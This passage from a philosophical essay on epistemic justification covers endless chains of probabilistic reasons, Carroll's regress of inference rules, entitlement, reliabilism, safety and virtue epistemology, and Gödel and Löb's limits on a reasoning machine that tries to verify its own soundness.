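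The final premise appears only in the last term. Its probability pₙ lies between 0 and 1, so it can change the result by at most (a − b)ⁿ. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, then a − b = 0.7, and the probability of the claim is as follows:

| Links to the final premise | If the premise is certainly false | If the premise is certainly true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.723 |
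| 10 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
| 20 | 0.666 | 0.667 |

At ten links, whether the final premise is true hardly affects the probability of the claim. As the chain gets longer, both columns approach b / (1 − a + b), which is 2/3 here. An endless chain has no final premise, but the claim it supports still has a definite probability.

C. I. Lewis had argued that this was impossible. He multiplied the probabilities along the chain and concluded that if nothing in it were certain, the probability of the claim would shrink to zero. Ten factors of 0.9 give about 0.35, and a hundred give less than 0.00003. But this calculation leaves out b, the chance that the claim is true even if its reason is false. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Hans Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter.

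The role of b also suggests an answer to Ginet. Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss an endless line of firefighters, each of whom gets water from the next. If they could get water no other way, none of them would have any unless someone stood at a lake. But if rain sometimes fills a bucket along the way, the firefighter nearest the fire may have water even though the line never reaches a lake.

A finite agent can use the result without having an endless chain of reasons. It can decide how much error it can tolerate and stop when further reasons couldn't change the answer by more than that. The number of reasons it needs depends on a and b. Three intermediate reasons are enough to place the claim's probability between 0.844 and 0.906 when a = 0.95 and b = 0.45, but when a = 0.99 and b = 0.04, even fifty only narrow it to between 0.742 and 0.815.

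Jeremy Gwiazda objects that calculating where a series leads is different from having the reasons in it. Adam Podlaskowski and Joshua Smith imagine Carl, who can do every calculation of this kind but doesn't understand some of the reasons the numbers belong to. They deny that his calculations justify him in believing anything on the list. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They claim that justification involves some respect for the rules of probability, but not that following them is enough.

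Unfortunately, the influence of every remote reason fades, including the good ones. In the table, a claim that rests directly on a premise that is certain has a probability of 0.9, while one that rests on it through ten links has only 0.676. Klein and Jeremy Fantl have both written that a longer series of reasons makes a belief more justified. If justification rises and falls with probability, that is false here, because lengthening the chain moves the probability closer to its final value, which may lower it.

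### When nothing fades

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, so that each claim is true exactly when its reason is. This happens when someone solves an equation by reversible steps. For example, x = 4 exactly when 2x = 8, and 2x = 8 exactly when 2x + 3 = 11. The formula then becomes p₀ = p₁ = p₂ = … = pₙ. The claim therefore has the same probability as the final premise, however long the chain is. An endless chain, which has no final premise, leaves the claim's probability undetermined.

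In chains that come close to this, the final premise's influence fades slowly. If a = 0.999 and b = 0.001, the final premise can still change the result by 0.98 after ten links and by about 0.14 after a thousand. If a and b vary from link to link, the influence may never disappear. For example, if a − b is 3/4 at the first link, 8/9 at the second, 15/16 at the third and 1 − 1/(n + 1)² at the nth, the product of these differences is 3/4 after one link, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three, and it never falls below 1/2. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that such cases arise only when a approaches 1 and b approaches 0 quickly enough, and they regard them as exceptional.

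They are less exceptional in mathematics, where people value proofs because the steps are secure. A valid proof makes a equal to 1, so fading depends entirely on b, the probability that the theorem is true if the axioms are false. b may be high for 2 + 2 = 4, which most of us would still believe if someone refuted A2. It is much lower for a theorem whose proof is the only reason to believe it. An agent that relies on such a theorem can't ignore the axioms just because the proof is long.

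### What supports a and b

The calculation assumes values for a and b. A foundationalist can object that these are now the final premises, and that Atkinson and Peijnenburg have replaced one unsupported belief with two for every link in the chain. The claim's final probability also depends heavily on these values. If b were 0.4 at every link instead of 0.2, the probability would be 0.8 instead of 2/3. If b stayed at 0.2 and a were 0.8 instead of 0.9, it would be 0.5.

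Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that a and b come from observation and experiment. Their main example is a bacterium called Barbara, who may have inherited a trait from her mother. Researchers can examine many batches of bacteria to find out how often daughters have the trait when their mothers do and when their mothers don't. They can then use these two frequencies to calculate the probability that Barbara has the trait, without knowing anything about her earliest ancestor. If the trait were a magical power to turn princes into frogs, the calculation would be the same, but nobody would have observed the frequencies.

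They add that a and b are a different sort of premise from a traditional basic belief. A basic belief is a belief that something is so, while a and b are probabilities of one thing if another is or isn't so.

The difference doesn't remove the need for support. Researchers who measure a and b must believe that particular bacteria had the trait, which is a claim that something is so. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say they assume that there is a real world and that empirical facts can justify some claims. Their argument therefore shows how an agent with some justified probabilities can reach others, but not how the agent came to have any. It is also unclear where a and b would come from in arithmetic, since no one can count how often 2 + 2 = 4 in cases where A2 is false.

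The agent could try to support a and b with further reasons. Fumerton had already observed that each link then needs a reason, the link to that reason needs another, and endless series multiply in every direction. He thought finite minds should find this "downright depressing". Atkinson and Peijnenburg are more optimistic. They show that adding one such reason produces the same equation as giving the original claim two reasons. Under some simplifying assumptions, such as that the reasons are independent, a whole network of these reasons also settles on a value that its starting points don't affect. The equation is a form of the one that generates the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal.

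But each round of support leaves the agent with more unsupported numbers than before. To work out a and b from a further claim B, the agent needs six numbers: the probability of the original claim for each of the four combinations of its reason and B being true or false, and the probability of B when the reason is true and when it is false.

The influence of the numbers at distant links also fades, and this helps a finite agent more. In the ten-link chain, raising b from 0.2 to 0.4 at the tenth link changes the result by less than 0.01, while the same change at the first link adds about 0.07. The agent can therefore use rough values for most of the chain, but it still needs good values for the nearest links. If it has no reason for those values, they are final premises whose influence hasn't faded.

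### An endless series for any claim

Even if a finite agent could have an endless series of reasons, such a series might be too easy to produce. Without weighing a jar, someone could claim that it weighs more than 1 kilogram because it weighs more than 1.1, and that it weighs more than 1.1 because it weighs more than 1.11, then 1.111 and so on. Each reason guarantees the one before it, and none appears twice. Someone else who hasn't weighed the jar could claim that it weighs less than 1 kilogram because it weighs less than 0.9, then 0.89, then 0.889 and so on.

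John Post and Aikin describe a way to build an endless series of reasons for any claim P. The first reason is "Q, and if Q then P". The reason for that is "R, and if R then (Q, and if Q then P)". The series continues in the same way, with a new letter at each step. Replacing P with "not P" gives an equally good series for the opposite claim.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a condition that seems to block this. No reason for a claim may be equivalent to a conjunction that includes the claim. In the logician's sense of "if", "Q, and if Q then P" is equivalent to "Q and P", so the condition rules it out as a reason for P. But the condition rules out far too much, because any statement that implies P is equivalent to that statement together with P. For example, the axioms A1 and A2 could not be reasons for 2 + 2 = 4.

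Atkinson and Peijnenburg think the objection defeats endless chains of entailment but not chains of probability. This reply has some merit, because an agent can't consistently give both a claim and its denial a probability of 2/3. But an agent that is free to make up a and b can choose numbers that give 2/3 to either the claim or its denial, whichever it prefers. The objection then becomes a question about what supports those numbers.

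Klein replies that, except in paradoxical cases, the conditions for a reason to be available will never let an agent have both series. The jar example suggests how this might work. If a woman has read 1.3 kilograms on a scale, her beliefs imply that the jar weighs more than 1.1 kilograms, more than 1.11 and so on. They don't imply the series for the opposite claim, so only the first series is available to her. But it is available because of the scale reading, which would justify her just as well if she had never thought of the series. Andrew Cling has raised the more general worry that whatever an infinitist adds to tell good endless series from bad ones might be enough for a theory of justification without endless series.

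## Justification without understanding

Klein's series of reasons grows because someone keeps asking what supports the latest one. A reasoner can face an endless series even when nobody disputes her premises. This happens in Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895.

### The Tortoise's demands

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion from Euclid's first proposition. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

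- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and it dares Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant that Z follows. The Tortoise grants this and still doesn't accept Z, so he asks for another premise, and then another. The first three are:

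- **C:** If A and B are true, then Z is true.
- **D:** If A, B and C are true, then Z is true.
- **E:** If A, B, C and D are true, then Z is true.

When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise says there are several million to go.

The Tortoise grants every premise Achilles asks for, so a better premise wouldn't help Achilles. He needs the Tortoise to infer the conclusion from the premises already granted, and each added premise only states that the conclusion follows from them. A reasoner must therefore at some point simply follow a rule.

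Formal logic has the same limit. Logicians can replace almost any rule with an axiom. For example, instead of a rule for inferring P from "P and Q", a theory can have the axiom "If P and Q, then P". Many textbook systems of propositional logic keep only one rule, modus ponens. Without it, such a system would prove nothing except its own axioms, however many it had. But logicians can use rules without logical axioms, as in natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s.

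Philosophers of logic now regard Carroll's dialogue as a classic, but nobody published a reply to it in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. In 1958, Peter Winch concluded from the dialogue that learning to infer means learning to do something. This explains how a reasoner reaches the conclusion, but not why she is justified in drawing it, since people can also learn to follow bad rules.

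### Blind reasoning

In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Boghossian considers the demand that a reasoner be able to tell, by reflection, that her premises are a good reason for her conclusion. Suppose a woman infers that the streets are wet because it is raining and, if it is raining, the streets are wet. To satisfy herself that this is a good inference, she might reason as follows:

1. If an inference has the form of modus ponens, it is valid.
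2. This inference has that form.
3. So it is valid.

But this is another use of modus ponens, so the demand applies to it too. She could claim to see directly that the first inference is valid, but if she has to combine that insight with her premises to reach her conclusion, she faces the Tortoise's regress again.

The opposite view, that an inference is justified whenever its rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, is too permissive. Boghossian showed this with an invented word, "flurg". The rules for using it also never lead from truths to a falsehood, but following them doesn't justify a conclusion that needed Wiles's proof.

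Boghossian holds that reasoning can be blind but blameless. The thinker can't give a reason for the rule she follows, but she isn't irresponsible in following it. The difficulty is excluding bad rules. Suppose a man who grew up among gamblers thinks that a coin that has landed heads five times is due to land tails. If he has never met anyone who thought otherwise, we can hardly blame him, but his prediction isn't justified.

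Boghossian's own test, which he also uses in his account of epistemic analyticity, is whether people need the rule to have a concept they can't do without. The gambler's rule fails because people can understand "coin" and "tails" without it. Induction fails too, since the anti-inductive agent, which expects the sun not to rise because it always has, understands "sun" and "rise" as well as we do. If blind reasoning can be blameless only by passing this test, the reasoning behind most of our beliefs about the future is no more blameless than the gambler's.

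### Hinges

In *On Certainty*, a set of notes written from 1949 to 1951 and published in 1969, Ludwig Wittgenstein suggests that some commitments are not the kind of thing we justify. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who claimed to know that he had two hands. Wittgenstein replies that, in normal circumstances, Moore could offer no evidence more certain than the claim itself, so it is odd to speak of evidence at all. Doubting something also requires taking other things for granted. A chemist who doubts a result doesn't also doubt that the apparatus exists, because she would then have no way to test the result. Wittgenstein compares such commitments to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn, and he extends the comparison to mathematical propositions.

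This describes well how people inquire, but a hinge can be false. One of Wittgenstein's examples of certainty is that nobody has ever been on the moon, and his notes were published in the year of the first landing. He allows for such changes by comparing our picture of the world to a river whose bed shifts over time. He also imagines people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and says that when both sides run out of reasons, they can only try to persuade each other. If our hinges are no better than theirs, it is hard to see why ours should justify anything.

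### What an inquirer may take for granted

*Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (Wright 2004) opens with a line from *On Certainty* about being content to accept many things. Wright tries to improve on this by arguing that people have a right, which he calls an *entitlement*, to rely on certain presuppositions without evidence.

Wright's theory starts from what he calls a cognitive project, a question together with a procedure for answering it. Horsten, in *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, quotes Daniel Waxman's example of finding out the time by looking at a watch. This presupposes, among other things, that someone set the watch correctly and that it has kept running. A presupposition is a condition such that, if we had reason to think it failed, we would no longer be justified in trusting the answer. We are entitled to a presupposition if it meets two further conditions:

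- We have no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue.
- Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

Russell thought we are more certain of 2 + 2 = 4 than of the premises from which we prove it. If he was right, we can support the arithmetic axiom A2, x + S(y) = S(x + y), with more secure claims such as 2 + 2 = 4. The second condition then rules out accepting A2 without justification. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a better candidate for such acceptance, because someone who doubted it could also doubt the assumptions used in its known proofs.

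Wright grants that an entitlement isn't a reason to think the presupposition true, so it permits us only to trust the presupposition or take it for granted, not to believe it. He says that someone who accepts a proposition acts in all respects as if she believed it. Horsten objects that she would then say yes when asked whether she believes it, which leaves little difference between accepting and believing.

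Wright's main target is a proof of the external world in the style of Moore:

1. It looks to me as if I have hands.
2. So I have hands.
3. So there is an external world.

He thinks the argument gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion, because the step from 1 to 2 is reasonable only for someone who already takes 3 for granted. Jim Pryor disagrees. He thinks someone with an open mind about the external world can learn from the argument that it exists, although the argument won't help a person who already doubts it. Martin Davies thinks someone using the argument needs only a right not to doubt 3, which is less than a right to trust it.

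Carrie Jenkins objects that Wright recommends trust because it has good results, and that good results alone are never a reason to adopt such an attitude. Horsten answers that Wright treats entitlements as basic facts about rationality and doesn't derive them from their results.

Payoffs matter for a kind of entitlement that Wright calls strategic. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, revisits its prototype, Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that if the frequency of some event settles towards a fixed value in the long run, then anyone who keeps predicting the frequency observed so far will eventually get as close to that value as she likes. If it never settles, no method will find such a value, so she loses nothing by trying. But many other methods have the same guarantee. Someone could predict a frequency of one half for the first billion observations,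 whatever she saw, and then switch to the observed frequency. A finite agent may never make enough observations for the guarantee to separate good methods from bad ones.

Entitlement may also be too easy to get. Before 1902, Frege had no sufficient reason to think Basic Law V was false, and no more secure principles to derive it from. By Wright's two conditions, he was probably entitled to presuppose it. That seems fair to Frege, but it shows that someone can be entitled to presuppose an axiom that makes their foundations contradictory.

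### Leaching

If we merely take the foundations for granted, Wright himself asked, what stops this status from leaching upwards "like rising damp" into the beliefs we have properly investigated? Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, repeat the question and defend the reply that accepting such foundations is risky as far as the evidence goes, but we are still entitled to the ordinary knowledge claims that rest on them. *Epistemic Entitlement and the Leaching Problem* (2016) argues that the objection is still live.

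Suppose a woman wakes up and wonders whether it is snowing. She thinks there is a 0.30 probability that it is snowing and she is about to see it, a 0.01 probability that it isn't snowing but she is dreaming vividly that it is, and a 0.69 probability that there is neither snow nor any appearance of it. Then it seems to her that she sees snow. This rules out the third possibility, so the probability of snow rises to 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97. But the probability that she is only dreaming of snow also rises, from 0.01 to about 0.03. She would have the same experience if she were dreaming, so the experience can't count against the dream. However clear the view from her window, this experience can't raise the probability of snow above 0.99, the probability she gave at the start to not having such a dream.

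*Problems for Wright's entitlement theory* (2021) uses a probabilistic form of the leaching problem to argue that, in important cases, non-evidential support for a foundation can't secure evidential support for the ordinary beliefs that rest on it. Wright could say that entitlement permits the woman to start with 0.99 confidence that she isn't dreaming of snow. The sceptic will ask why 0.99 rather than 0.5, and by Wright's own account there is no evidence to cite.

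Wright's view faces another problem. *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* points out that ordinary propositions entail the foundations they depend on. For example, "I have hands" entails that there is an external world. If a person knows that she has hands and can deduce that there is an external world, she would seem to know something she had merely trusted. If she can't know that there is an external world, it is unclear how she can know that she has hands.

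Doubt about a mathematical axiom doesn't affect every theorem equally, because some theorems would be likely even if the axiom were false. Suppose an axiom has a probability of 0.9, and a theorem that follows from it would have a probability of only 0.1 if the axiom were false. The theorem then has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, so it is almost as doubtful as the axiom. An arithmetic sum that would still have a probability of 0.99 if the axiom were false has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999.

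### Reliable processes

Reliabilists think the agent's own view of her foundations matters less than how well her methods work. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Perception and other processes that don't start from beliefs need only be reliable. Reasoning and memory do start from beliefs, so those beliefs must be justified, and the processes must yield mostly true beliefs when given true ones. The regress therefore ends in beliefs that come from reliable processes like perception. The agent doesn't need to know that these processes are reliable, or even that they exist.

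Tyler Burge holds a more moderate view of this sort. According to Graham and Pedersen's *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, he distinguished entitlement from justification in a 1993 paper, more than ten years before Wright did. In Burge's sense, we are entitled to rely on competences such as perception and memory because they are a guide to the truth when they work normally in normal conditions. He also thinks we are entitled to accept what we understand when someone presents it as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to.

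Elizabeth Fricker calls this last principle a "charter for gullibility", since people often say false things and adults know much about when to trust them. Burge replies that small children believe what others tell them before they have the experience or even the concepts to assess a speaker. He has a point about arithmetic, since most people believed their teacher about 2 + 2 long before they could judge whether teachers are reliable. Fricker's requirement is more plausible for an adult who has learned that textbooks contain errors.

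The classic objection to reliabilism is Bonjour's story of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. The process is reliable, but to him the belief is no better than a hunch. Horsten answers that we have good grounds to doubt clairvoyance, because other people don't seem to have it, and that nobody is warranted in relying on a doubtful process before testing it. This answers the objection but brings back part of what reliabilism left out, the agent's own grounds for doubt.

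Horsten applies a similar view to the axioms of set theory. A good mathematician responds to an axiom's simplicity, fruitfulness and explanatory power and comes to accept it, usually without constructing an argument. She can use the axiom of choice in a proof without first working through a philosophical defence of it. Horsten calls her belief warranted rather than justified, because he reserves "justified" for beliefs held for reasons. In the wider sense used so far, she would be justified without being able to say why.

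Whether she is justified depends on how reliable her responses are, which is hard to specify. A single belief comes from many processes, some more general than others, so the answer depends on which one we assess. Philosophers call this the generality problem. If the process behind Frege's basic laws was "accepting what seems to be a law of logic", five of its six results were true. If it was "accepting what seems to be a law about extensions", its record was much worse. Goldman's definition doesn't specify which description to use.

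### Beliefs that could not easily have been false

Some philosophers replace general reliability with safety, a condition on the particular case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, its foremost defenders are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa. In its basic form, the condition is that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. In Bertrand Russell's example, a man looks at a clock at noon, and it shows twelve because it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief that it is noon is true and he has good reason for it, but if he had looked a few minutes later, he would have been wrong. His belief is therefore unsafe, and he doesn't know that it is noon.

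A belief can be highly probable without being safe. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be 99.9999 per cent certain that it will lose, but she doesn't know that it will, because it could easily have won with a slightly different draw. If each of a thousand independent claims has a probability of 0.999, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. *Probability and Danger* (Williamson 2009) argues that in extreme cases a person can nevertheless know such improbable truths. If none of the thousand claims could easily have been false, then they are all true together in every situation close to the actual one. Combining safe claims therefore preserves safety even as the risk of error grows, which gives Williamson an answer to leaching that Wright doesn't have.

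In *Absolute Provability and Safe Knowledge of Axioms* (2016), Williamson applies this to axioms. His question is whether some mathematical truths are beyond the reach of any possible proof. Raatikainen's review of *Gödel's Disjunction*, the book in which the essay appeared, reports his conclusion that every mathematical truth is provable in principle. The argument can be put as follows:

1. Take any mathematical truth, including one that our axioms don't settle.
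2. There could be creatures whose brains evolved in such a way that they find this truth obvious.
3. The truth could not have been false. And given how their brains work, the creatures could not easily have come to believe something false in its place.
4. Their belief is therefore safe, and they know it to be true.
5. They can use it as an axiom, and from an axiom it takes only one line to prove it.

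In its review of *Gödel's Disjunction*, the IMA, a British mathematical institute, singles out these creatures as the book's most intriguing idea. They cannot defend their axiom or explain why it is true, but they can't help finding it obvious, as we do with A2.

An example using the continuum hypothesis shows how little this requires. The hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither prove nor disprove it. Suppose one species naturally finds the hypothesis obvious and another naturally finds its negation obvious. If the hypothesis is either true or false, one of the two species is right, and on Williamson's view it knows that it is right. The other species feels just as sure, and neither could find out by reflection which of them is right.

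The third step of the argument has two halves because safety is hard to apply to truths that could not have been false. If A2 is true in every possible situation, no one can believe it falsely, so every belief in A2 is safe on the basic definition, even one adopted because of a coin toss. Robert Nozick's older condition, that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false, doesn't help either, because there is no situation in which A2 is false. Nozick didn't apply the condition to necessary truths.

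Pritchard's remedy is to look at other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. If the coin had landed the other way, the person would have wrongly rejected A2. Justin Clarke-Doane similarly asks whether she could easily have given a false answer to the same question by the method she actually used. The restriction to the same method is essential. In an example from Smith's *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics*, a man reads the time from a well-kept phone. He could easily have asked the stranger beside him, who likes to lie about the time, but that doesn't make his belief unsafe, because asking is a different method.

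By this standard, belief in the axiom of choice doesn't look very safe. Clarke-Doane points out that competent mathematicians and philosophers disagree about such axioms, and that someone who had read different books or gone to a different graduate school might easily have rejected one she now accepts. If there is a single true set theory, she could easily have been wrong. He suggests that the belief is safe if mathematical pluralism is true. This is roughly the view that every consistent theory is true of some objects. On this view, a person who rejects the axiom of choice has true beliefs about a different kind of set, just as non-Euclidean geometry is true of a different kind of line.

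Smith objects that an expert who rejects pluralism could insist that she means to deny the axiom of choice for sets in the ordinary sense, and we would need a strong theory of meaning to say she doesn't. It is no easier to say that she would have used a different method, because the generality problem arises again. People choose among foundational axioms by weighing how plausible various considerations are, and she would have been doing that in either case.

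Beliefs about A1 and A2 are much safer, because hardly any education leads people to reject them. The induction schema is probably somewhere between these and the axiom of choice, since Nelson rejected it but persuaded few other mathematicians to do the same.

### The fuel gauge

If a belief can be justified without the agent knowing that its source is reliable, she may be able to use the source to show that it is reliable. Jonathan Vogel made this objection in 2000 with the example of a driver named Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works perfectly, but she has never checked it and has no information about whether it works. Each time she looks at it, she reasons as follows:

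1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

She believes the first statement because she sees the gauge and the second because she trusts it. She repeats this with many other readings, finds that the gauge has been right every time, and concludes by induction that it is reliable.

Each step seems to meet the reliabilist's conditions, since Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge, deduction and induction are all reliable. But she has only compared the gauge with itself. A gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record. Since she was bound to get this result whether or not the gauge worked, it shouldn't change her confidence in the gauge.

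Frege could have done something similar in 1893. He could have noted that each of his six basic laws seemed true and, trusting that impression, concluded that it was true. He would then have judged his sense of what is a law of logic to be right in all six cases, even though Basic Law V is false.

A reliabilist can reply that we should assess Roxanne's procedure as a whole. Anyone who follows it will conclude that their gauge is reliable, whether or not it is, so the procedure is a poor way of telling good gauges from bad ones. The reply is sensible, but it depends on describing her process as "checking a gauge against itself" rather than as a series of separately reliable steps, and Goldman's definition doesn't require that description.

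Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. But if they must know this first, they can't learn it by using the source, and for perception or memory as a whole there may be no other way to learn it. Van Cleve thinks we must either allow such easy knowledge or accept scepticism. Wright's answer in the gauge case is that Roxanne presupposes the gauge is reliable each time she relies on it, so her readings can't give her a reason to believe that it is. On this view, we may have to trust our most basic sources without ever having a reason to believe they are reliable.

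### Two grades of knowledge

Most people want to say that Roxanne knows how much fuel she has but doesn't know whether her gauge is reliable. Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge allows both claims. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares a believer to an archer. A skilful shot can hit the target without hitting it *because* it is skilful, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back. Sosa calls a shot *apt* if its success is due to the archer's skill. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. The man who looks at the stopped clock reads it competently, but his belief is true by luck.

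Animal knowledge is apt belief, and reflective knowledge also requires the person to believe aptly that her belief is apt. Roxanne may have animal knowledge that the tank is full, if reading a working gauge counts as a competence. She could gain reflective knowledge by measuring the fuel with a dipstick, but not by rereading the gauge, because rereading it shows no ability to tell a working gauge from a faulty one.

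The same division applies to arithmetic. The child with the pebbles may have animal knowledge that one more pebble makes one more in all, though she can't defend it. A mathematician who knows how people test such principles, and how similar impressions have misled others, is in a better position even if she is no more confident. One of the two species that disagree about the continuum hypothesis might have animal knowledge of the answer, but neither would have reflective knowledge. Reliabilists can therefore be right about animal knowledge, while Bonjour can be right that an agent with only animal knowledge lacks something worth having.

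Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflective knowledge is worth as much as Sosa thinks. People who reflect on their own reasoning often invent flattering explanations of it, which make them more confident but no more accurate. Sosa can answer that such reflection isn't apt, so it doesn't produce reflective knowledge. But then a person can't tell just by reflecting whether she has reflective knowledge.

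Reflective knowledge doesn't remove final premises either. The mathematician has an apt belief that her belief in A2 is apt, but this second belief may be only animal knowledge. To know it reflectively, she would need an apt belief about the competence behind it, and so on. She might justify her trust in A2 by the many times people have counted things and found that it holds, but this relies on her memory and their reports. She can examine those too, but only by using another competence that she isn't examining at the time.

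## Whether an agent can prove its own axioms sound

An agent that reasons in a formal theory usually can't use that theory to prove its own axioms sound, much as Roxanne could not test her fuel gauge by reading it again. A theory of arithmetic can describe its own proofs, so the agent can try to prove the theory's reflection principle, which states that whatever the theory proves is true. But in 1931 Kurt Gödel announced a result that rules this out for almost every theory anyone would want to use. Such a theory can't even prove that it is consistent, unless it is inconsistent.

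### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For a theory T, let Prov(A) be the arithmetical formula that expresses "T proves A". The statement that T is consistent is then "not Prov(0 = 1)". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to T if a program can recognise T's axioms, if T contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and if Prov meets three conditions, given here as in *The Unprovability of Consistency*:

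- **P1:** If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- **P2:** T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- **P3:** T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

Peano arithmetic (PA) meets all three, though the proof of P3 takes about a dozen pages. The theorem is:

*If T is consistent, then T does not prove "not Prov(0 = 1)".*

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general theorem under the same conditions:

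*If T proves "if Prov(A), then A", then T proves A.*

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if Prov(A), then A" only when it also proves A. This may be surprising, since the sentence means only that A is true if T proves it. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If Peano arithmetic (PA) doesn't prove the conjecture, it also doesn't prove that the conjecture is true if PA proves it.

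Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's if A is 0 = 1:

1. Suppose T proves "not Prov(0 = 1)".
2. A conditional with a false first part is true, so T proves "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1.
4. T also proves that 0 is not 1, so T is inconsistent.

Löb's own proof resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and its first part holds too, so 0 = 1. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, then 0 = 1. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and 0 = 1 after all. Arithmetic escapes the paradox because it can't define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, however, and Gödel's methods yield a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if Prov(S), then A". Now assume, as the theorem does, that T proves "if Prov(A), then A":

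1. By P1 and P2, T proves that if Prov(S), then Prov(if Prov(S), then A).
2. By P2 again, T proves that if Prov(S) and Prov(Prov(S)), then Prov(A).
3. By P3, Prov(S) already implies Prov(Prov(S)). So T proves that if Prov(S), then Prov(A).
4. By the assumption, T proves that if Prov(S), then A.
5. That conditional is equivalent to S, so T proves S. By P1, T proves Prov(S).
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves A.

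### A consistency proof that would reassure nobody

Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof wouldn't help us tell whether the theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

A consistent theory can also prove that it is inconsistent. Assuming PA is consistent, one example is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If this theory led to a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So the new theory is consistent, yet it proves that PA is inconsistent and therefore that it is inconsistent itself. It also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound, since its added axiom is false.

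Gödel's theorem matters more for proofs in one theory about another. David Hilbert hoped to prove all of mathematics consistent in a weak theory that nobody doubts. But if ZFC, the standard theory of sets, can't prove its own consistency, then Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove ZFC consistent either, because ZFC proves everything that PA proves. ZFC does prove that PA is consistent, but anyone who doubts PA will doubt ZFC more.

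Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof for Peano arithmetic (PA) is more informative. He used only very elementary arithmetic and one principle that PA can't prove, a form of induction along an ordering much longer than the natural numbers. Someone who finds that principle more evident than PA's own induction schema learns something from the proof, but Edward Nelson, who rejected the schema, would not have.

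### A proof too long to check

Most mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound without having a proof of it in PA. An agent that may act only on what it has proved can't rely on such a belief. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine M that reasons in a theory S, which includes PA, and may perform a certain action only after verifying a statement A. To save time, M builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A.

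M now knows that S proves A, but to conclude A it needs the conditional "if Prov(A), then A". S proves this conditional because it proves A. In general, though, M can find a proof of the conditional only by finding a proof of A. M therefore has to fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

Sometimes M can't do even that. Let A be the statement "No proof of 0 = 1 in PA has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", and let S be PA. M can quickly show that PA proves A:

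- If A is true, someone with enough time could go through every shorter string of symbols and confirm that none is a proof of 0 = 1. The record of that search can be turned into a proof of A.
- If A is false, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including A.

But Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that if PA is consistent, the shortest proofs of such statements grow roughly in proportion to the length specified in the statement. The proof of A is therefore too long for any machine to write down. M has a short proof that A is provable, but its rules never let it act on A.

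Letting M act on Prov(A) as well as on A takes care of both cases, but Weaver describes others that it misses. Suppose M needs to know that every number n has a property F. M may be able to prove that, for each n, S proves F(n), but not that S proves the general statement. For example, let F(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S", so that the general statement expresses the consistency of S. By the argument just given, S proves that, for each n, it proves F(n). But if S is sound, it proves neither that every n has F nor that this is provable in S.

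M may also prove "A, or S proves A" without being able to prove either half. Either half would permit the action, but M doesn't know which one holds.

Deleting every mention of provability before applying the rule doesn't work either. PA proves "If PA proves that it is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the two references to proving, this becomes "If PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the claim that PA is inconsistent.

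### Building a successor

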